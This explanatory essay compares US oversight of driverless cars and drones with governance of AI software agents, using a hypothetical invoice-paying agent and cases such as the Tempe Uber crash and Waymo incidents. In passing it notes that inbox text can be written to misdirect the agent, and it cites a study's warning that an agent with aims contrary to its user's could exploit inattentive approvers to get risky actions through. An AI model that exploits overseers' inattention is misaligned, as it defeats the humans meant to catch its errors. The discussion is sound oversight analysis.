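# What the Regulation of Driverless Cars and Drones Shows About Overseeing AI Agents

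## How driverless cars, drones and software agents are governed today

A driverless car is a road vehicle with an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Both move among people who never agreed to take part in a trial. US agencies issued the first federal guidance on automated vehicles and the general rules for small commercial drones in 2016. Software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, browsers and payment accounts, are newer, and no US agency is responsible for them the way one agency is responsible for car safety and another for flight. Some lawmakers and researchers have therefore looked to vehicle regulation as a model. Its usefulness for software agents depends on how the vehicle rules work and which facts about cars and drones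 make them work.

### Cars: federal rules for the vehicle, state rules for the driver

In US road safety law, the federal government has traditionally regulated the vehicle, and each state has regulated the person driving it. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a guidance document from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the duties of each. NHTSA sets and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and manages recalls. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA does not approve new models before sale. States license drivers, register vehicles, enact and enforce traffic laws, and carry out inspections. They also handle insurance and liability, according to *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Where a federal standard exists, a state may not set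 a different one for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, which is an example of preemption.

The split between federal regulation of vehicles and state regulation of drivers made sense while the two were separate. Driving software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. Manufacturers install it as equipment, so its design seems to fall under NHTSA's authority. But it also yields, merges and stops at junctions, and states have always judged how well drivers do that.

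Harvard Law School's *Regulating driverless cars* describes a driverless car at a four-way stop in San Francisco that begins to move just before the last pedestrian reaches the kerb. California law tells drivers to wait until the pedestrian is across. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, explained that the car breaks the rule because people break it. A human driver who did this would commit a single offence, but software can repeat it at every similar crossing, in every car that runs the same version, and correcting it requires a change to the design. Yet NHTSA, in its guidance, asks states to leave the safety design and performance of driving software to the federal transport department alone.

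Federal regulators have been slow to write rules for automated vehicles. The Congressional Research Service lists eleven NHTSA rulemakings on the subject since 2018, and the agency has finished one. That rule, from 2022, covers how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, not how well its software drives. A 2020 proposal for a framework that would cover the software's driving has not moved past the analysis of public comments.

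The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote many of its older standards for vehicles with a steering wheel, pedals and a human driver. A manufacturer that wants to leave out these controls can petition for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but by March 2026 NHTSA had granted only one such petition. Most driverless cars on the road therefore still have these controls, even though no one is meant to use them. NHTSA does have strong powers to act after something goes wrong. It can investigate and require recalls, and since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes.

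States have filled much of the gap in rules that apply before harm occurs. By February 2026, 43 states had passed legislation on automated vehicles, with differing rules on permits, commercial service and whether a backup driver must sit in the car. On 28 April 2026, California adopted new regulations that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as the most comprehensive in the nation.

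### Drones: one agency for all flight

The air has no such split. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the aircraft, the pilot and the airspace. Congress first told it to bring drones into the national airspace in 2012, and the agency has done so in what FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* calls a phased, incremental approach. Three sets of rules matter most:

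- Part 107, introduced in 2016, lets a certified remote pilot fly a registered drone of under 55 pounds within sight and, in general, no higher than 400 feet.
- Remote ID requires a drone in flight to broadcast its identity and position, and the position of its control station or take-off point.
- Part 108, so far only a proposal, would permit routine flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the aircraft directly.

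Drone operators can ask the FAA to waive most Part 107 restrictions if they show that the flight will be at least as safe as it would be under the restriction. FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations (Part 107)* (2020) lists flight at night, over people and beyond line of sight among the most common requests. FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) made the first two standing permissions, with conditions. Flight beyond line of sight is still approved case by case. In November 2026, AIN's *FAA Grants First High-seas BVLOS Waiver to Skyways* (2026) reported a waiver for a single company, whose drone will inspect a pipeline on its way to a Shell offshore platform.

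Part 108 would end that queue, but it is behind schedule. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and 16 months after that to issue the final rule. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost a year after the September 2024 deadline, so the final rule was due by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December. One sticking point is that the proposal would, in some circumstances, make a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position give way to a drone. The FAA reopened public comment on that question in January 2026.

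The proposal would also move responsibility from the pilot to the operating company. Part 107 puts most of its duties on an individual pilot, who must hold a certificate. Under Part 108, the company would be responsible for training, appoint a supervisor for overall safety and assign a coordinator to each flight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the rule an early test of whether the United States can regulate autonomous systems at scale in shared infrastructure.

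### Software agents, and one that pays invoices

A software agent is an AI system that receives a goal and then chooses and carries out a series of actions with digital tools, such as email, a browser, code or payments. It is usually built on a general-purpose AI model. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) uses the term "scaffolding" for the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a way to reason through a task. A standing order at a bank is not an agent, because somebody fixed the sum and the payee in advance.

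Other definitions are wider. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions and finds autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, in every one. It adds three dimensions: how much effect the system has on the world, how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can handle. It then profiles a Waymo driverless car alongside chatbots and a game-playing program. By that measure a driverless car is already an agent, so comparing driverless cars with software agents means comparing two kinds of agent.

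At the end of 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes an earlier survey of 67 agents, three quarters of which specialised in operating computers or in software engineering. Agents have since moved into jobs where mistakes do more harm. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) reports that security teams are beginning to let agents detect and contain cyberattacks, and warns that a wrong response can disrupt critical services.

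A joinery workshop with a dozen staff, for example, might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens each supplier's email, reads the attached invoice, checks it against what the workshop ordered and pays it from the company's bank account. An AI company built the model, and an accounting-software firm built the agent on top of it, so both are developers. The workshop is the deployer because it put the agent into service, and the bookkeeper who gives the agent tasks is the user.

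No public official tested this agent before it gained access to the bank account, and the workshop needed no permit to switch it on. General law still applies, including contract, negligence and payments law. But the think tank interface, which looks to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 for guidance, says the standard of "reasonable care" used to decide negligence claims has yet to be clearly adapted to AI agents. Other rules apply to the model or to particular uses. The European Union's AI Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, while US regulators apply older sector laws to AI in hiring, credit and housing.

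### The argument over the comparison

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who became a senior safety adviser at NHTSA in late 2021, draws five lessons from self-driving cars in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

Cummings argues that removing the driver moves human error into the code, where it is harder to find. Failures are also hard to predict. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas that braked hard for no obvious reason. Statistical guesswork is a poor substitute for judgment under uncertainty. In June 2022 a robotaxi run by Cruise stopped halfway through a left turn because it had wrongly predicted the path of an oncoming car, which then hit it. Models also need maintenance as the world changes. Another Cruise car ran into an articulated bus in March 2023 after its software estimated the position of the rear end from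 the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Small failures add up across a system, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the control centre and boxed in a motorist. Cummings concludes that companies should not police themselves, and that agencies should define operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits.

The weakest support for her argument is the claim that driving software and language models work on the same principles and so fail in the same ways. She wrote in 2023 that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information", which is out of date now that agents can finish a day's skilled work. The lessons about upkeep and pile-ups hold even if that claim is wrong. If an update to the underlying model made thousands of invoice agents misread the same new invoice layout on the same morning, the result would be much like the problems with the bus and the stranded taxis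 combined, however much the systems differed internally.

Not everyone sees the record as a case for more control. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* blames Congress for failing to pass two bills that would have sped up the introduction of driverless cars, and notes that more than 278,000 people died on US roads from 2018 to 2024. It makes a fair point that delay has victims, but the figure is little help in estimating how many, since it counts every road death, and the institute itself grants that the bills would not have prevented them all.

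Other doubts concern the comparison itself. One is that cars are too physical to compare with software agents. The best line for this view comes from Cummings, although she was arguing the other way. She expected nothing worse than nonsense from a language model, whereas "a self-driving car can kill you." *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI in physical machines, also puts the law on autonomous vehicles and the law on "virtual agentic AI" in separate groups. The contrast was sharper when the typical language model only produced text. The workshop's agent moves money, and an agent that shuts down part of a hospital's network in response to a suspected attack could injure people. Physical danger still justifies stricter rules for cars than for most office software, but the methods of oversight may overlap.

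The objection that cars are too narrow a comparison is harder to answer, because driving, though difficult, is one task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that a decade of AI policy developed around systems built for one task. An evaluator of such a system knows what it is supposed to do and roughly what inputs it will meet, and can expect a colleague to reproduce the result. An evaluator of a general-purpose model has none of these advantages. The same model may write a children's story and a legal brief, and a rule broad enough to cover both will give little guidance on either.

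Wang and her co-authors still recommend regulation, but aimed at uses and at the whole chain of risk behind each use. An agent that a workshop has set up to pay invoices is one such use, and it is much more like a car than its underlying model is. This is true only while the agent is limited to invoices. If the bookkeeper can also ask it to negotiate a lease, the objection applies again.

### Four features that vehicle rules rely on

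This dispute is hard to settle for vehicle regulation as a whole, because a permit and a crash report depend on different facts. Four such facts come up repeatedly. The list is a working test for this comparison and has no legal standing, and only some of the four may be true of a software agent.

A robotaxi company prepares for a city by repeatedly driving the same streets in test mode, as Fagan describes in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, and then keeps its cars inside that area. A regulator can set the same boundary. The invoice agent works with only one inbox and one bank account, but anyone can write to the inbox. A message may contain a forged notice of new bank details, or text written to misdirect the agent. Developers and deployers can build limits where none exist. Kang and colleagues, for example, would authorise security agents only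 within a stated scope, and only where people can interrupt the agents' actions, recover from them and reconstruct them from evidence.

Harm from cars and drones usually leaves visible traces. When a car hits something, people notice, and its cameras and other sensors help investigators work out what happened. Part 107 can require a drone pilot to report any serious injury, or property damage of $500 or more, within ten days because somebody can usually see the injury or the damage. If the agent pays $4,800 to a fraudster, the payment looks like any other on the bank statement. The workshop finds out when the real supplier asks for its money, and it may never find out if the agent has merely paid a small bill twice. The agent may well have logged every step, but there is no visible crash to prompt someone to read the log.

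*A countable measure of exposure.* Exposure is the amount of activity over which failures are counted, usually measured in miles for cars. Using miles, an industry review cited by the Congressional Research Service reported 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than a human benchmark over roughly 7 million driverless miles. Miles are an imperfect measure, since the cars keep to limited areas and each software update may change how they perform. The workshop can at least count invoices, so three wrong payments are an error rate of 1% over 300 invoices and 0.1% over 3,000. No such unit covers agents in general, because a "task" can mean one payment or a week of programming, and an error rate per task would count both the same.

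Waymo is a named company running its own fleet of robotaxis on a known software version, so an agency knows whom to write to and which software is at issue. This isn't true of many other vehicles. Private owners drive cars with driver assistance, and drones have so many different owners that the FAA requires people flying under Part 107 to register each drone. With agents, responsibility is spread along a chain of firms, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the builder of a model may not know what others later do with it. In a single week, the AI company might update the model, the accounting-software firm might rewrite the agent's instructions and the workshop might raise its payment limit. A supplier complaining of a wrong payment could then go to any of the three, and possibly none would know exactly which combination of model, instructions and limit had been running. But if the AI company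 hosts the model on its own servers, it can know which version answered each request and can change the model for every customer at once. In that one respect, the workshop's agent is more like a robotaxi than a privately owned car is.

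## Levels of automation and the human supervisor

A human supervisor's job depends on how much of the work the machine does. For road vehicles, the usual way to describe that division is J3016, a standard from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. California has written the standard into its law. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, limits the term "automated driving system" to systems that fit Levels 3, 4 or 5.

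### What the six levels describe

The levels divide up what engineers call the dynamic driving task. California's definition covers a driver's moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination. The fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. A person may take over the driving, or either the person or the system may bring the vehicle to a stable stop.

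| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who provides the fallback | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | No sustained automation |
| 1 | Human and system, one function each | Human | Human | Within its ODD |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Within its ODD |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system asks | Within its ODD |
| 4 | System | System | System | Within its ODD |
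| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The most important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer itself for hours, but the person in the seat is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 that person may look away but must respond when the system signals that it needs help, while at Level 4 nobody has to respond.

A level describes who has which duty, not how well the system drives. A shuttle that circles a campus at 15 mph with nobody ready to take over is at Level 4. A car that can steer itself across a continent while its owner watches is at Level 2, though it may be much more capable than the shuttle.

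The level also reflects what the maker intends. California's rules cover vehicles "designed with the goal" of reaching Levels 3 to 5, and a test vehicle still counts as autonomous if someone sits in it to monitor the system. During testing, a Level 4 prototype may therefore rely on a human who does everything a Level 2 driver does. A company might prefer a lower label because Level 2 cars need no autonomous vehicle permit, so the California DMV does not have to accept the company's label. It can consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage when it classifies a vehicle.

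### Supervisors outside the vehicle

California distinguishes two kinds of remote human help for a car with an empty driver's seat. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, but the car keeps driving itself. If a lorry blocks the lane, a remote driver would steer around it, whereas an assistant might confirm that the lorry is parked and leave the car to find a way past. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department reworded both definitions to match J3016 after companies objected to earlier drafts.

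Remote drivers face stricter rules than remote assistants. Each driver needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence, and a record free of at-fault injury crashes and recent drink-driving or drug-driving convictions. An assistant needs company training and a valid driving licence. The original proposal would have required assistants to hold a permit too (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A foreign licence is acceptable, so remote staff may work abroad, according to the California State Assembly's briefing for state legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

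Lighter rules for assistants make sense if bad advice is less dangerous than bad steering. It often is, because the car's software still detects obstacles. But the car requests help in the situations its software handles worst, where the software may be unable to catch bad advice.

Remote staff also serve a whole fleet, and many of its cars can need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly briefing. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The rules also require companies to describe how they decide how many assistants to have available, but let them choose the number.

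Part 108, the proposed rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, would similarly divide supervision between the company's operations supervisor and a flight coordinator who could step in. Neither would need the pilot's certificate that Part 107 requires. The proposal assumes that the aircraft will largely fly themselves, so safety would depend less on one person's flying skill and more on how well the company organises its supervision.

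### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. It was the first US death involving a self-driving vehicle, according to AP's *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019). Uber's experimental driving system had been in control for about 19 minutes, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel.

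The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, counting back from the impact:

- **5.6 seconds:** At 44 mph, the radar detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle that was not in the Volvo's path.
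- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds:** The classification switched back and forth between a vehicle and an unknown object.
- **2.6 seconds:** The software classified her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then, a tenth of a second later, travelling along the next lane.
- **1.5 seconds:** She became an unknown object again, now partly in the Volvo's lane. The software planned to steer around her.
- **1.2 seconds:** The software classified her as a bicycle directly in the Volvo's path. It was too late to steer around her, and the software began a one-second pause during which it held back the brakes.
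- **0.2 seconds:** The pause ended. An alarm sounded as the software began a plan to slow the car gradually.
- **0.02 seconds:** The safety driver took hold of the wheel. The Volvo hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

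Uber added the pause deliberately because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the safety driver could take over. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

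Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It might therefore have saved Herzberg's life when the far more ambitious system did not, even though J3016 classes automatic emergency braking as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment.

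That left the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five.

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had video of its drivers but rarely checked it. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported. The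 NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors.

Only the safety driver faced prosecution. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

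### Does a human supervisor make a system safe?

The driver broke a basic rule, and an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. But the NTSB described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and the job made complacency likely. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Earlier on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was about to disengage, and the driver took control three seconds later. So this driver could respond to a clear request, but in the emergency the alarm gave a fifth of a second's notice. The job required the driver to notice, without being asked, the rare moment when the software was wrong.

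A supervisor can prevent harm only if they are paying attention, recognise the error, and have the time and means to correct it. Putting a person in the driver's seat guarantees only the means. After the crash, Uber addressed some of the other conditions by putting a second person back in the car, monitoring operators' attention in real time, keeping the Volvo's emergency braking on, and letting its own software brake hard even when that could not prevent a collision. Under these measures, the human is one of several safeguards and also needs supervision.

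Time is less of a problem for the joinery workshop's invoice agent than for a car at 44 mph, because the agent can hold a payment until the bookkeeper answers. But attention is just as hard to maintain. After approving 500 correct payments in a row, the bookkeeper may approve the next one without opening the invoice, and the records will still show that a human checked it.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

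Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a scale for software that starts from the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Applied to the invoice agent, their five levels would look like this:

1. **Operator:** The bookkeeper runs the payments and calls on the agent for help, perhaps to find a total on an invoice.
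2. **Collaborator:** The bookkeeper and the agent divide the work, and the bookkeeper can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant:** The agent plans and carries out the work but asks for advice, such as which supplier can wait. The bookkeeper can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. **Approver:** The agent contacts the bookkeeper only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential, such as a large payment.
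5. **Observer:** The bookkeeper can read the log and switch the agent off, but has no other control.

As with cars, an agent's level is separate from its ability, and the same model could work at any of the five levels. But the numbers do not match SAE's. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its operational domain, while a Level 4 agent still stops for approval. The "user" in Feng's scheme can also be another AI agent, so an agent could be at Level 4 without any person approving anything. This matters if a regulator wants the level to indicate human oversight.

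Feng and colleagues recognise the problem of complacency, listing "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions at Level 4. They add that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. Such an agent would be harder to supervise than the Tempe car, which was not trying to mislead its driver.

They also propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would test the agent privately, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the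 certificate before working with the agent. If a change to the agent or its environment invalidated the certificate, as it could, the developer would have to renew it, perhaps through a quicker review if the change was small.

The proposed test for assigning a level depends partly on the agent's ability, which the scale is meant to exclude. The evaluator first runs the agent with no human help and assigns Level 5 if it succeeds often enough. Otherwise, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. Suppose the invoice agent pays bills without asking anyone and gets one in ten wrong. It might fail the unaided round, pass once an evaluator approves each payment, and be assigned Level 4, although nothing would make it wait for approval in the workshop. A better test for a certificate would check whether the agent can act without permission, however badly it does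 so.

### Autonomy and the power to act

An agent's autonomy level, even if accurate, doesn't measure how much harm the agent could do. Feng and colleagues, whose five levels grade only autonomy, distinguish it from the power to act. An agent that can use only a calculator, for example, may run all day without supervision and still have little of that power.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's autonomy separately from what they call its efficacy. Their autonomy scale adapts SAE's six levels to agents in general. Their efficacy scale combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reached through human intermediaries, or physical. They give autonomy level 3 to both the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when it has access to tools. The language model is also at level 3 on efficacy, but AlphaGo is at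 level 1 because a program confined to a board game can affect little else. A Waymo car is at level 4 on both scales.

The efficacy scale fits payments poorly. The invoice agent falls between two of its categories because it moves no physical object but can send money without a human intermediary. The scale also does not separately rate whether anyone can undo an action, although the two authors suggest reversibility as a possible addition.

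Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, build their scale around that question. They keep Feng's five user roles and add five levels of "agency", meaning what an agent can perceive and affect. The lowest level covers models that only reason about the text they receive. The next three cover, in order, agents with safe internal tools, agents that can read outside sources, and agents that can make easily undone changes. The highest covers agents whose actions, such as payments, are hard to reverse. The bookkeeper's approval does not move a payment down this scale, because the money is just as hard to recover afterwards.

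The two scales constrain each other. Safin and Balta argue that the less a human is there to correct mistakes, the less power the agent should have. One way to reduce its power is to hold each payment as a draft until someone releases it. Another is to build limits into the payment tool, so that it rejects payments to any account that is not on an approved list. This second limit resembles the emergency braking that Uber switched off, because it works even when the main system is wrong and no human notices.

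### When the level changes within a task

One objection to all these scales is that an agent rarely stays at one level. In a single morning, the invoice agent might read the inbox with nobody watching, pay a regular supplier, and then stop to ask about an unfamiliar account. Calling it a Level 4 agent would describe only the last of these steps, and a certificate for the whole agent would have to cover the most autonomous step.

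One solution is to assign levels of automation to actions. California's vehicle rules already do something similar by assigning a level to each feature of a driving system. A car can have one feature that needs constant supervision on the motorway and another that does not in slow traffic. For agents, Safin and Balta describe two ways to change the level at a particular step. A checkpoint always stops the work for human review, while an escalation stops it only when the agent's own assessment, such as a low confidence score, indicates that it needs help.

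In one example, a public body used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. At first, an expert checked every document before it went out. As accuracy improved, the designers removed that checkpoint and sent only low-confidence cases to the expert. The agent then worked at Level 5 on most documents and at Level 4 on the doubtful ones.

This saves a lot of human attention, but it relies on the system to recognise its own errors. The Uber software did not recognise its error until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it reported no fault during the trip. A forged invoice that the agent reads with complete confidence would never trigger an escalation. For a payment to a new account, the workshop would do better with a checkpoint, which works however confident the agent is.

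Attaching levels to individual actions can miss harm that builds up over several harmless steps. If the bookkeeper must approve payments above $1,000, three payments of $900 would need no approval. Changing a supplier's bank details looks minor and is easy to undo until the next payment goes to the new account. The workshop would therefore need to limit the total as well as each payment, and to treat a change of bank details as seriously as the payments that follow.

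## Operational domains: limits on where a system may act

A Level 4 car needs no human driver as long as it stays within its operational design domain (ODD). The California DMV, following the SAE standard, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in a British standards vocabulary, lists the usual kinds of condition: environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

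The word "designed" in the definition is important because an ODD records what the maker built the system to handle. It is easy to confuse with a geofence or a list of abilities. A geofence is a line on a map that the vehicle must not cross. It can enforce the geographical part of an ODD, and emergency officials in California can impose a temporary geofence, but a car inside its geofence can still be outside its ODD if the road ices over. A list of abilities, such as recognising cyclists or merging onto a motorway, describes what the system can do, while the ODD describes where and when the maker expects those abilities to work.

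A permit condition is a limit that an authority sets, and it may be tighter than the ODD. On 21 November 2025, the California DMV approved a larger ODD for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo also needed consent from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. The commission gave it on 14 August 2026 in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). For almost nine months, San Diego was inside the approved ODD, but Waymo could not charge passengers for driverless rides there.

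### Writing a domain

A usable ODD breaks the conditions into attributes and gives each a range. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the industry standards body ASAM, gives two examples. A motorway system might be limited to four-lane divided roads in dry conditions, and a slow shuttle to set urban routes that it shares with pedestrians and cyclists. Governments are starting to require such descriptions internationally. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained in March that the draft required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic.

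Developers need to do more than list the conditions in which a vehicle may operate. The University of York's engineering guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, asks them to show that the vehicle operates safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

California's permit application requires much the same. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, a manufacturer must name the ODD and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also list restricted conditions, explain how the system identifies weather it should stop for, and describe how the vehicle will react. The vehicle might hand control to a person, move out of the traffic lanes, or continue to a safer place before stopping. The rules call the end state a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the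 risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) includes the very wide ODD that the DMV approved in November 2025, which covers every type of road, all speed limits and all hours. It also covers "all rain, fog, and other conditions", except that the cars may not run driverless when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The only other firm limit is the boundary on the map. If a car encounters conditions outside its limits, its software should be able to bring it to a minimal risk condition.

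Waymo also says it may at times adjust the limits for some or all of its cars by place, hour or weather. The filing therefore sets out only the outer domain that the state approved, not the inner one that Waymo changes from day to day.

### Boundaries set by regulators

Regulators can also set some of the limits themselves. Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports that California did this in April 2026, when it lifted its ban on driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. Driverless trucks may not use local roads with a posted limit of 25 mph or less unless the road is on a direct route between freight hubs, distribution centres, charging stations or other non-residential sites. The California DMV wanted to keep the trucks away from complicated places such as residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres.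 It had also planned to make companies list every local road they would use, but dropped this after they objected that the list would be hard to maintain as fleets grew.

This rule depends on a truck's route as well as its location, so a map alone cannot show where the truck may drive. A truck travelling from a warehouse to a charging station may use a 25 mph street that lies directly between them, but it breaks the rule if that street is a detour from its direct route. To check compliance, an inspector has to know where the trip began and where it will end.

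The rules also cover roadworks and emergencies that force a truck off its route. Remote staff must follow the directions of police or traffic controllers. If the detour conflicts with the truck's height, length or weight limits, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can use the new route. The truck may take an alternate route for safety, but not to keep a delivery on time.

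The FAA sets most of the limits on where drones may fly, and the default limits are the same for everyone. The pilot of a small drone must keep to Part 107's limits on height and line of sight, and needs permission to enter controlled airspace, such as the airspace around a busy airport. The pilot can check these limits by reading the altitude, watching the drone and consulting a chart.

The proposed Part 108, which covers drone flights beyond the operator's sight, would sort the ground into five categories by population density and set stricter conditions for flights over denser areas. Density is a reasonable stand-in for the number of people a falling drone might hit, but it is an average. A field classed as nearly empty could hold 5,000 people on the afternoon of a fair, so density categories also need a separate rule for crowds.

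### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Next Web (2026) reported that the road was in San Antonio, Texas, and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected driving systems because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

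Under the ODD in Waymo's California filing, a flooded road would count as inside the car's domain. The filing accepts all rain and all "other conditions" short of widespread snow or ice, and it does not mention standing water, so a car following it would have had no boundary to detect. The filing does not govern a car in Texas, but it shows how the company writes an ODD.

The recall report gives no cause, but the car had identified the water as a possible hazard, which shows that its sensors worked. The failure was that, on a road of that speed, the car did not reliably stop after detecting deep water.

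Waymo changed the limits the same day. It used weather-based controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on the recall four days later, and in May the company was still developing a permanent fix. The interim remedy keeps the cars away from places where they are likely to meet floodwater, so it works even if a car would misjudge the flood. It does not make the cars any better at judging water, and it probably means refusing some trips on roads that turn out to be dry.

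### The San Francisco power cut

Most of the Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 were in a situation the company had planned for. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

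In a filing to the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

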